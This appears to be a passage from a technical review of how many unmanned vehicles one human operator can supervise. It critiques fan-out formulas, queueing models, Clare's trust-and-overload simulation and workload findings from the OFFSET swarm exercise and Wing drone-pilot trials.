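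Crandall and Cummings tested the formulas with 12 people, who each supervised two, four, six and eight simulated robots in eight-minute missions. The robots fetched objects from a maze, and the operator had to get all the robots out before time ran out. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map, which stood in for analysing sensor data. The number of objects collected rose with the number of robots up to six and then levelled off, but people lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. The best team size was therefore between four and six.

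None of the methods predicted this consistently. The fan-out predicted by the first formula rose almost in proportion to the number of robots in the missions where the measurements were taken. The formula treats neglect time as a property of the robot, but neglect time also depended on the operator. People with two robots kept redirecting them, which shortened the neglect periods, while people with eight tended to leave each robot alone until it arrived. Robots in larger teams also travelled deeper into the maze. Adding waiting time made the predictions more consistent, but they were too low.

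Fan-out is even harder to apply to OPS-USERS, because the formulas assume that the operator serves each vehicle separately, while an OPS-USERS operator approves one task list for all of them. A fifth vehicle would need no commands of its own, though it might find targets sooner and so give the operator more to label. The number of tasks is probably a better guide to the operator's limit than the number of vehicles.

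### The operator as a queue server

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, deals with tasks directly. Targets to label, chat messages and replan alerts arrive and wait in a queue, and the operator, called the server, deals with them one at a time. In the simplest version, tasks arrive at random and vary randomly in length, with short tasks more common than long ones. The average wait before the operator starts a task is then

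average wait = average task length × utilization ÷ (1 − utilization)

If tasks take ten seconds on average, the waits are:

| Utilization | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 seconds |
| 70% | 23 seconds |
| 80% | 40 seconds |
| 90% | 90 seconds |
| 95% | 190 seconds |

Waits grow steeply as utilization rises because the operator can clear a backlog only in spare time. Raising utilization from 90% to 95% adds little work but halves the spare time, so the average wait roughly doubles.

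The exact figures depend on the assumptions. Waits would be half as long if every task took exactly ten seconds, and longer if tasks came in bursts. The formula also gives a long-run average, but a ten-minute mission may end before a long queue builds up.

People can also change the queue, for example by ignoring a replan alert or answering an urgent message first. To study this, Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, had 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft. One version of the display highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at once and recommended changes. Operators could ask to postpone an attack, and requests were almost certain to be approved if made 15 minutes ahead but were never approved at the last moment. Operators became fixated on improving the whole schedule, so managing the queue became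 another task. Those who reached their limit adopted two very different strategies, with varying success, so a model with a single rule for choosing the next task would not describe everyone.

### Where the 70% limit comes from

In queueing theory, high utilization is risky because tasks wait longer, but the waits rise smoothly, with no threshold at 70%. In the example, raising utilization from 70% to 80% adds 17 seconds to the average wait. That delay could be serious if a target is about to escape but harmless if the task is a message that needs an answer within five minutes.

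In Clare's model of the operator, utilization hardly affects the value of the operator's interventions up to 70%. Above that, their value falls steeply and reaches zero at 100%. Clare took the 70% threshold from earlier research on supervisory control (Schmidt, 1978; Rouse, 1983; Cummings and Guerlain, 2007; Nehme, 2009) instead of estimating it from OPS-USERS data.

The OPS-USERS experiments offer limited support for a 70% utilization limit. In the missions with a high task load, the extra work done by operators who stayed above 70% did not measurably improve the results, but a limit of 65% or 75% could explain this about as well. The 20-minute missions can't show which limit is right, because simulated utilization in them averaged 41% and never exceeded 70%. Clare found that changing the limit made little difference to the model's results for missions with a moderate workload.

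Because utilization leaves out monitoring, an operator with a lot to watch may be overloaded even at 60%. An average can also hide peaks. Someone who is fully busy for half a mission and 40% busy for the other half averages 70%, but may miss several alerts in the busy half. Designers can reasonably treat 70% as a warning sign, but there is little evidence that performance starts to fall at exactly that point.

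### Clare's model of trust and overload

Clare's Collaborative Human-Automation Scheduling model (2013) simulates a whole mission in steps of an eighth of a second. It is a system dynamics model, which represents how quantities influence one another over time through feedback. Clare intended it to let designers try changes to software or training without running an experiment for each one.

The model measures success by how much of the map the vehicles have searched. It divides the map into 4,150 cells and calculates

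new cells searched per second = (planner's contribution + operator's contribution) × unsearched share of the map

Clare estimated the planner's contribution at 2.9 cells per second from a mission in which the operator accepted every plan unchanged. If half of the map is unsearched and the operator's search tasks add 2 cells per second, the vehicles search (2.9 + 2) × 0.5 = 2.45 new cells per second.

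Two feedback loops largely determine the operator's contribution. In the first, the operator notices, after a delay, how fast the vehicles are searching. If they are slower than expected, the operator gradually loses trust in the planner and creates more search tasks, so the vehicles cover more ground. Better results then restore the operator's trust, and the operator intervenes less. The loop therefore regulates search speed somewhat as a thermostat regulates temperature.

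The second loop represents overload. Each search task takes about three seconds to create and leads to more replanning, so frequent interventions raise utilization. Above 70% utilization, interventions begin to lose their value. If overload halves the operator's contribution in the example, the vehicles search (2.9 + 1) × 0.5 = 1.95 new cells per second. This disappoints the operator, who then trusts the planner even less, intervenes more and becomes busier. In one simulation of a mission with a high task load, the harm from overload began to outweigh the benefit of additional search tasks at about 80% utilization.

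In a third loop, expectations drift towards the results the operator sees, so the operator can get used to poor ones and stop trying to do better.

The link between search tasks and results is the most important part of the model and one of the least certain. Clare estimated it from three averages:

| Missions | Search tasks per two minutes | Operator's contribution (cells per second) |
|---|---|---|
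| Worst 26 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| All 60 | 2.9 | +0.7 |
| Best 11 | 4.4 | +2.0 |

He then drew a smooth curve through these points. The 60 missions include the other two groups, so the points give less information than three separate measurements would. The operators in the best missions may also have put their search tasks in better places, in which case the curve overestimates how much an average operator would gain by creating more search tasks. When Clare changed each of the model's settings by 10%, the midpoint of this curve had the largest effect, changing the area covered by up to 7%.

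The model is even less informative about the value of replanning. It sets the number of replans at a fixed multiple of the number of search tasks, and replanning affects the simulated mission only by taking up the operator's time. Less replanning can therefore never make the simulated results worse if the number of search tasks stays the same. On a real mission, a search task does nothing until the operator approves a plan that includes it. The model omits this benefit of replanning, so it is of little use for choosing an alert interval.

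### How well the model fits the experiments

Clare adjusted the model to match the average course of the missions in earlier experiments. He measured the fit with R-squared, the share of the variation over time that the model reproduces, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Measure | 20-minute missions | Ten-minute missions, alerts every 30 seconds | Ten-minute missions, alerts every 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
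| Area covered | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Workload (utilization) | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Search tasks created | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Replanning rate | 0.04 | Supplied as an input | Supplied as an input |

The model fits the area covered very well, workload only moderately and the replanning rate hardly at all. Clare attributes the workload mismatch to a simplification in the model, which represents the time spent on messages, targets and weapon launches as a straight line, although it rose and fell in the experiments.

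The model's replanning rate was off by about 13% on average, so it got the general level roughly right despite an R-squared of 0.04. R-squared can be low simply because there is little variation to explain. But the model did not reproduce when operators replanned more or less often, which a designer would need to know to predict how operators will respond to alerts.

For the ten-minute missions, Clare supplied a constant replanning rate as an input, so the model did not predict it. The model closely fits the search-task data from these missions, but those data cover only five two-minute periods per mission, and the fitting procedure could adjust five characteristics of the operator, such as initial trust and how quickly it changes. The procedure had to match the area covered and the workload at the same time, which makes the result somewhat more meaningful, but a model with this many adjustable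 values can fit a few points closely even if it does not represent the causes correctly.

### Why a good fit to area covered is weak evidence

The area covered is a running total, so it can only rise, and it rises more slowly as the vehicles run out of new ground, whatever the operator is thinking. For example, in Clare's own test with the obedient operator, trust, workload and interventions were all switched off, yet the model matched the area covered in that mission with an R-squared of 0.99, using only one adjustable number, the planner's search speed.

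For the average 20-minute mission, the formula for new cells gives a gently flattening curve if the operator's contribution stays constant. The best straight line fits this curve with an R-squared of about 0.98, even though it ignores the operator and assumes that the vehicles never run short of unsearched map. A high R-squared for the area covered therefore shows very little about how people decide to replan.

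A high R-squared can also hide large errors. In the 20-minute missions, the model came within 2% of the final area covered, but its average error over the whole mission was 18%. It mostly underestimated how much the vehicles had covered early on. A stricter test would compare the predicted and actual new area covered in each minute, using missions not used to fit the model.

The same problem affects Clare's test of the model on a different system, in which pairs of people supervised 24 simulated robots searching a building for victims. In the model, he replaced search tasks with manual control of a robot. The R-squared was about 0.99 or higher for the number of victims found, which is also a running total, but ranged from 0.23 to 0.96 for how often people took control.

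The people who took control most often found no more victims than those who took control moderately often, which is consistent with overload. However, Clare had no utilization data for this experiment and used the time spent on manual control instead. The robots may also have been finding nearly as many victims as they could in the time available. This test suggests that the model can be adapted to other systems, but it provides no evidence about replan alerts because the system had none.

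### Predictions for trust and expectations

A model faces a harder test when it predicts an experiment that nobody has run yet. Before the priming experiment, Clare used his model to predict how much of the map the vehicles would cover under different conditions:

| What varied | Predicted area | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comments about the planner: complaints, none or praise | 68.6%, 62.7% or 60.3% | No significant difference (p = 0.984) |
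| Reference line on the progress graph: high or low | 67.5% or 62.7% | No significant difference (p = 0.961) |
| Progress graph: immediate or two minutes late | 66.1% or 63.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.486) |

None of the three predictions held for the participants as a whole, but the feedback loops are not necessarily wrong. To predict the effect of the comments, Clare had to guess how much they would change trust. Based on how satisfied the people who wrote them had been, he assumed that complaints would lower readers' trust by 23% and praise would raise it by 12%. In the experiment, the praise group trusted the planner only 24% more during the missions than the complaints group, about half the assumed difference. With this smaller difference in trust, the model would have predicted a gap of perhaps four percentage points in area, which an experiment with 16 people per group could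 easily miss.

The high reference line was meant to raise operators' expectations, but it mainly discouraged them. Clare later reran the model with a much smaller increase in expectations, and its predictions fell within one standard error of the results. This is weak support for the model, because he chose the new value after seeing the data, and a model in which expectations had no effect would probably have fitted too. The delayed graph was also a poor test, since operators could still judge their progress from the shading on the map.

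The prediction about comments matched the results for gamers, but the two groups had only five and six gamers, so the margins of error were wide enough that quite different predictions would also have matched.

The experiment gives better support to some of the model's individual steps. Participants regularly rated their trust, their expectations and the system's performance. On average, their expectations were higher than their performance ratings, and the gap grew to about 10% while trust declined, as the model assumes. But this doesn't show that one change caused the other, since tiredness or boredom could have affected both over the same 20 minutes. So far, the model is more useful for generating hypotheses than for replacing experiments.

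### Simulating one event at a time

Discrete-event simulation represents a mission as a series of separate events, such as an alert arriving or an operator finishing a message. Suppose a replan alert arrives 30 seconds into a mission while the operator is labelling a target. The simulation might randomly assign six more seconds to the labelling and eight to a chat message that is also waiting, so the operator opens the Schedule Comparison Tool at 44 seconds. In another run, the labelling takes longer and the operator is still busy when the next alert arrives. After thousands of runs, researchers know the range of likely delays as well as the average.

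*A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, by Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, describes how to build a simulation of an operator supervising several vehicles from recorded missions. Researchers need a log of each vehicle's state and which vehicle the operator was serving at each moment. The simulation first draws a switching time from the log, during which the vehicles carry on as before. It then picks a vehicle as people did in similar situations, and draws what happens to that vehicle during the interaction and after the operator leaves it. These steps repeat until the mission ends. Crandall and colleagues report that models built this way described their missions accurately and could predict the effects of changes to the interface and the vehicles' autonomy.

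Crandall and Cummings had tried a similar simulation on the maze missions, averaging 10,000 runs for each prediction. It was reasonably accurate for the team size the data came from, but less so for very different sizes, especially when they used two-robot missions to predict larger teams. As with neglect time, people's behaviour changed with team size. They also became worse at choosing which robot to serve.

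Discrete-event simulation would probably suit replan alerts better than Clare's model in one respect, because it can follow a single alert while it waits for the operator. It also draws a new duration for each review, whereas the software Clare used drew one average duration and applied it to the whole mission. However, Clare's model represents gradual changes in trust, which a simulation based on logged actions includes only as far as they affected those actions.

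Both methods need data on how people respond to alerts. A simulation built from missions with alerts every 45 seconds would reflect habits formed at that interval, and people might behave differently with alerts every 120 seconds. Researchers could test this by building the simulation from the 30- and 45-second missions of the fixed-interval experiment, then using it to predict the results of the 120-second missions before looking at them.

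### When people choose to replan

Shaikh and Goodrich (2018), in *When does a human replan?*, consider what should prompt a person to reconsider a plan. In their system, a person tells one robot to cross a map quickly, stealthily or efficiently, or with some mixture of the three. The robot follows a suitable path while its software keeps looking for alternatives, because enemies may move. They propose four triggers for replanning:

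| Trigger | When it occurs |
|---|---|
| Time | At regular intervals |
| Change in intent | When the current path no longer matches the mixture the person asked for |
| Different kind of route | When the new path goes around an obstacle on the other side |
| User | Whenever the person pauses the robot |

To detect a change in intent, the software scores each path on each goal:

relative cost = (cost of the path − lowest cost) ÷ (highest cost − lowest cost)

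Suppose the possible paths have stealth costs from 10 to 50, where a higher cost means more exposure to enemies. A path with a cost of 20 has a relative cost of 0.25. If an enemy approaches and the cost of the same path rises to 45, its relative cost becomes 0.875 on the original scale, so it is no longer stealthy. The software compares the path's new balance of costs with the mixture the person chose, and prompts the person if the two differ too much.

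The improvement threshold in OPS-USERS, by contrast, triggers an alert only when the planner finds a better plan. If the enemy's approach makes every path equally dangerous, no alert is triggered, but the operator may still want to know that the mission is no longer stealthy. The trigger for a different kind of route could also help when two plans score almost the same but differ in a way that matters to a person, for instance because one abandons a distant bay. However, more triggers would interrupt the operator more often. To avoid annoying people, Shaikh and Goodrich planned to have a timed prompt between any two prompts of the other automatic kinds.

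Their paper proposes the triggers but does not test them with people, so the question in its title remains open. The recorded OPS-USERS missions could partly answer it. Researchers could divide each mission into ten-second periods and estimate how the chance of replanning depends on whether an alert has just sounded, how long ago the operator last reviewed a plan, and whether a new target or message has arrived. Consenters would respond mainly to the alerts, and dissenters to the time since their last review or to events on the map. If a model fitted this way could predict when new operators replan, it would provide evidence about their decisions, which a curve of area covered cannot do.

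## Field trials and working operations

The OPS-USERS simulation had perfect sensors and indestructible vehicles, whereas field trials expose the operator and the planner to faults, bad weather and poor radio links.

### Outdoor flights with the auction planner

In *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Macbeth and Cummings (2012) report two laboratory experiments alongside outdoor flight tests of a system in which a person and an algorithm schedule the vehicles together. They used the flights to examine how environmental uncertainty and vehicle failures affect such a system.

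*Flight testing a heterogeneous multi-UAV system with human supervision* (2012) reports outdoor flights that used the same kind of auction as OPS-USERS. Three quadrotors and a fixed-wing aircraft supported a resupply mission by an unmanned cargo aircraft. The operator added and changed tasks instead of commanding individual aircraft, and the aircraft divided the approved tasks among themselves. Thirteen of the 14 trials achieved their objectives. With so few trials, the true success rate could be between about 66% and nearly 100%.

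The system handled the failures common in field tests mainly because its designers had included tools to monitor the vehicles' health. The OPS-USERS planner has no information about vehicle health. If the screen doesn't show that an aircraft's motor is failing, the operator has little reason to object to a plan that gives that aircraft two more tasks.

The flights also produced churning, in which the planner keeps changing its assignments or routes. The researchers linked this to the uncertainties of flying outdoors. For example, two quadrotors might bid 10.0 and 9.8 points for the same task. If a gust or a position error can shift either bid by half a point, the task may pass back and forth, and an aircraft may turn around each time.

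In OPS-USERS the operator would not have to approve these swaps, but the same noise could affect replan alerts. If a new plan is 3% better but its calculated improvement varies between 0% and 6%, the calculated value will sometimes cross a 5% threshold. The operator then receives an alert for a plan that is not worth reviewing, and the improvement may have disappeared by the time the Schedule Comparison Tool opens. A threshold that works in simulation may be too low outdoors, unless the improvement has to last several seconds before it triggers an alert.

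### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

A much larger trial took place in November 2021 at a US Army urban training site at Fort Campbell, as the final exercise of OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

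Small aircraft and ground robots searched streets and buildings for printed tags that stood for enemies, explosives and pieces of intelligence. Some tags could disable a robot, which then needed a "medic" to revive it. On the main days of data collection, the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

One person, the swarm commander, supervised all the vehicles through a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the site. The team prepared a mission plan before each shift, and the commander started its phases with virtual buttons. The commander could also order other tasks, such as surveying a building, and either pick the vehicles or let the software choose them. The vehicles planned their own routes and could swap places when a battery ran low.

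Sounds and spoken messages announced events such as the loss of a vehicle or a failed order. Unlike replan alerts, they did not offer a solution, so the commander had to work out what to do next.

### How often the commanders were overloaded

Adams and colleagues estimated workload from a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone and a noise meter. Neural networks turned each 30-second stretch of data into estimates of cognitive, physical, auditory and speech workload. Every five seconds, the software combined them:

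overall workload = 100 × (measured parts + average values for missing parts) ÷ 70.4

The divisor is the highest total in the researchers' reference model. They classified a result of 60 or more as overload and one of 25 or less as underload.

Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, which is about half an hour in 17 hours. (The article gives 3.2%, apparently the result of dividing by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.) The longest spell of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, and none of the estimates showed underload.

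The 3.1% figure is less reliable than it looks. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task. That part of the estimate could not rise when a commander suddenly had more to watch, although one commander attributed 35% of his or her workload to vision. The noise meter also failed repeatedly, and the researchers replaced its bad readings with values drawn at random from the good ones. Both substitutions could hide overload. Stress could instead make workload look higher than it was, because it raises heart rate and breathing, and Adams and colleagues think that it inflated the estimates of physical workload.

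The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes. Across the 12 shifts with data, their average ratings were practically unrelated to the average estimates (correlation about −0.1). The shift with the highest average estimate had the lowest average rating. It took place in a hotel conference room on a rainy day, with simulated vehicles only. One of the two measures must be badly wrong about that shift, for which the researchers had no speech data.

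Self-ratings in the field also have a weakness. They depend on asking the operator, so they are most likely to fail when the operator is busiest. On 17 November, a distraction prevented the only rating that was due during a period of high estimated workload.

### What demanded the commanders' attention

The share of estimates in the overload range varied a good deal, and it did not follow the number of vehicles:

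| Period | Vehicles | Commanders | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 shift | Simulated only | 1 | 9% |
| 16 November, first 35 minutes | 91 real | 1 | 16% |
| 16 November, rest of shift | 91 real, 30 simulated | 1 | 5% |
| 17 November, 12:00 shift | 81 real, up to 125 simulated | 1 | 6% |
| 18 November, last shift | 140 real, 50 simulated | 2 | 0% |

(The last row covers only one of the two commanders. The vehicle numbers are those available, and not all of them were active.)

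The longest overload came on 17 November, when hardly any vehicles were moving. The radio network had failed repeatedly, the team had just restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander kept trying to issue orders while faults persisted. About half an hour later, the same commander was running more than 100 simulated vehicles, and the workload estimates stayed mostly in the normal range. Later in the shift, some of the older aircraft began to fall from the air, probably because of the wind. The commander could not call the others back until the display received data from them again.

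The first 35 minutes of 16 November were a demonstration for visitors, and the commander was supposed to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. So many launched at once that some blocked one another. Commanders normally wait for the vehicles to resolve this themselves, but this one intervened early. The highest workload estimate of the shift came while the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still stuck, and whether those coming back had finished their work or been hit. The longest overload of the shift came after the visitors had left and had a similar cause.

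Much of the workload therefore came from finding out what was going on. A replan alert does little to help an operator who is still doing that, and may do harm, since the operator has to judge a plan before knowing which vehicles can carry it out. A reliable count of working, disabled and stranded vehicles would probably help more.

In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an interview about the article, Adams says that workload rose while a commander was preparing an order and fell once it was sent. Launching the ready-made mission plan made no visible difference. This is encouraging for planners that propose complete plans, if the operator can accept most of them with few changes. But the OFFSET team had written and tested its plans beforehand, so the commander had nothing to evaluate at launch. An operator who opens an unfamiliar plan after a replan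 alert still has to evaluate it.

The commanders' worst moments came when they had to choose vehicles themselves. In one early shift that mixed real and simulated robots, the software assigned vehicles without distinguishing between the two kinds. One commander then had to pick out simulated aircraft by hand, knowing that a mistake could launch a real one near the safety crew, and reported feeling "red lined". Because of the fault, the commander had to switch from goal-based to vehicle-based control, with far more vehicles than anyone could command one by one. If a fleet is too large for manual control, the system needs another fallback, such as grounding every vehicle.

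Vehicles also dropped out and came back constantly. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) reports controlled studies in which workload stayed high after a small decrease in swarm size, while large changes in either direction seemed to reset it. If this carries over to the field, losing a few robots would probably give an overloaded commander little immediate relief.

### Who else was working

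Many others supported the person commanding the robots. Safety spotters watched the site, crew members changed batteries, and someone walked through the launch area with a device that revived disabled aircraft. The team leader sometimes told the commander which orders to give, and the experimenter relayed radio messages. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week, whereas the students in the MIT experiments typically had about half an hour of practice.

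Another OFFSET team divided the work differently. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes five roles: a commander, a swarm operator, a swarm health engineer, a field operations officer and support staff. The commander set the objectives and revised the plan but did not command the swarm directly. Such a team has one operator for the whole swarm but a staff of several people, even without counting those who change batteries. The Predator's crew was likewise only a small part of the staff behind each patrol.

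The exercises are good evidence that one trained person can direct a very large group of mostly self-sufficient robots for a few hours. They are weaker evidence that one person can direct 100 real vehicles at a time, because the simulated robots never blocked one another and always carried out their orders, and the shift with the most real vehicles had two commanders.

### Delivery-drone pilots at Wing

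Delivery companies offer a more routine setting. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) tested Wing pilots at one of the company's training facilities. The drones were simulated, but the pilots used Wing's own interface and saw live air traffic around Dallas and Fort Worth. The analysis covers six pilots; the researchers excluded a seventh because of wrong settings.

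Each pilot completed two one-hour sessions. The first had few drones in the air and the second had many:

| Condition | Launch sites | Pilots | Average drones in the air | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First session, version A | 10 | 3 | 27 | 33 |
| First session, version B | 24 | 3 | 31 | 32 |
| Second session | 24 | 6 | 76 | 96 |

The drones flew their deliveries by themselves. The pilot watched for crewed aircraft and bad weather and decided whether to pause the whole operation. Each session alternated quiet periods with events: one crewed aircraft coming near, then two, and finally a weather report bad enough to require a pause.

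Overall workload did not differ significantly between the conditions and generally stayed in the normal range. The pilots' situation awareness was good to very good. Adams and colleagues conclude that these results debunk the theory that pilots perform worse with more drones.

Six people are too few to support such a strong claim. All six supervised the large fleet second, when they already knew what kind of events to expect, so practice may have offset some of the extra difficulty. Many had said in the first session that they did not know what was coming. The awareness test was also lenient. When no crewed aircraft posed a problem, a pilot got credit for naming any aircraft on the screen as the most erratic, and the right answer to the other two questions was nearly always "no".

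Still, the result makes sense given where the pilots looked. They directed 49% of their fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) at the air traffic display and only 21% at Wing's interface. With the larger fleet, their gaze shifted further towards the air traffic. They were monitoring the airspace more than individual drones, and the number of crewed aircraft near a delivery area does not grow with the number of drones.

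The researchers had expected fleet size to make little or no difference to the pilots' performance, but their computer model predicted a higher workload with more drones. It used the formula

monitoring workload = a × (1 + 0.5 × ln n)

where a is the workload from one drone, n is the number of drones and ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 30 drones to 76 raises the result by about 17%, whereas a model in which every drone adds the same amount would multiply it by 2.5. But even the gentler formula was part of a model that predicted overload in every condition, with averages of 78 for the small fleets and 92 for the large one. The pilots' sensor-based estimates were mostly below 60. As with the fan-out formulas, the number of vehicles turned out to be a poor starting point for predicting what the operator would experience.

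### The weather report that pilots were slow to notice

The most useful result for the design of alerts is that pilots often took some time to notice a worse weather report. About two minutes into the last period, an experimenter replaced the weather text on the pilot's screen with the worse report, and the pilot should then have paused operations. A few pilots had still not noticed the change when the researchers next questioned them, two minutes or more later.

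The operators were professionals with a normal workload, and most knew roughly when to expect the weather report, yet the weather display received only about 3% of all fixations. Evidently, operators with plenty of spare capacity can still miss a change in a part of the screen where little happens. The evaluation did not test a sound announcing the new report, so it does not measure how much an alert would have helped. Still, an alert seems worth the interruption for this kind of event, which is rare, affects every drone at once, and has a clear right response.

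Adams and colleagues planned a second phase to vary factors that they do expect to affect pilots, such as the size and geographic diversity of the delivery area. These factors could well matter more than the number of drones. For example, a pilot responsible for two distant cities would have to watch two sets of air traffic and two weather reports.

### How a field trial could test an alert setting

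These trials show that the work is feasible and reveal which interruptions occur in practice, such as network failures, lost vehicles and bad weather. They do not measure the effect of a particular alert setting, because none of them compared one alert interval or improvement threshold with another.

Comparing whole shifts would not solve this. In OFFSET, the share of overload estimates ranged from zero to 9% between shifts, for reasons unrelated to alert settings. If a team used a 5% threshold one day and a 10% threshold the next, a change in the weather could easily make one look better than the other.

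A better method would be to choose the setting at random every 20 minutes within each shift, so that wind, crew and equipment would be much the same under each setting. The researchers would record how long each alert went unanswered, whether the operator changed the plan and what the vehicles did next. Some effects, such as an operator's annoyance at false alarms, would carry over from one period to the next, so the analysis should exclude the first few minutes of each period. Wing's simulator would suit a first test even better, because the researchers control when events occur and could add a sound to half of the weather reports.

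### Permitted ratios and workload

The law partly determines how many drones one person may supervise. In her interview, given soon after the OFFSET article appeared in 2023, Adams said that one person could not monitor several drones at once in US national airspace without very specific approvals from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The OFFSET robots flew in military airspace. According to the interview, published by Oregon State University, companies wanted one person to be responsible for 100 drones or more, and Adams presented the OFFSET results as a first step towards convincing the FAA. The rules may have changed by late 2026.

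In the Wing evaluation, the researchers set a "pilot ratio" of 35, 45 or 200 in the simulator to control how many drones took off, and the highest setting produced at most 96 in the air. These numbers are not permissions to fly that many drones either.

Even an actual authorization would not measure the pilot's workload. If a company may assign 30 drones to each pilot and each drone needs ten seconds of attention an hour, the pilot spends five minutes of the hour, or 8%, on them. If each drone needs a minute, the pilot spends half the hour. Ten encounters with crewed aircraft at three minutes each would add 30 minutes, whether the company flew 30 drones or 90. The same permitted ratio leaves the pilot 55 minutes free in the first case and none in the last, so a regulator who wants to limit workload would need to know how often the drones and the airspace need the pilot's attention.
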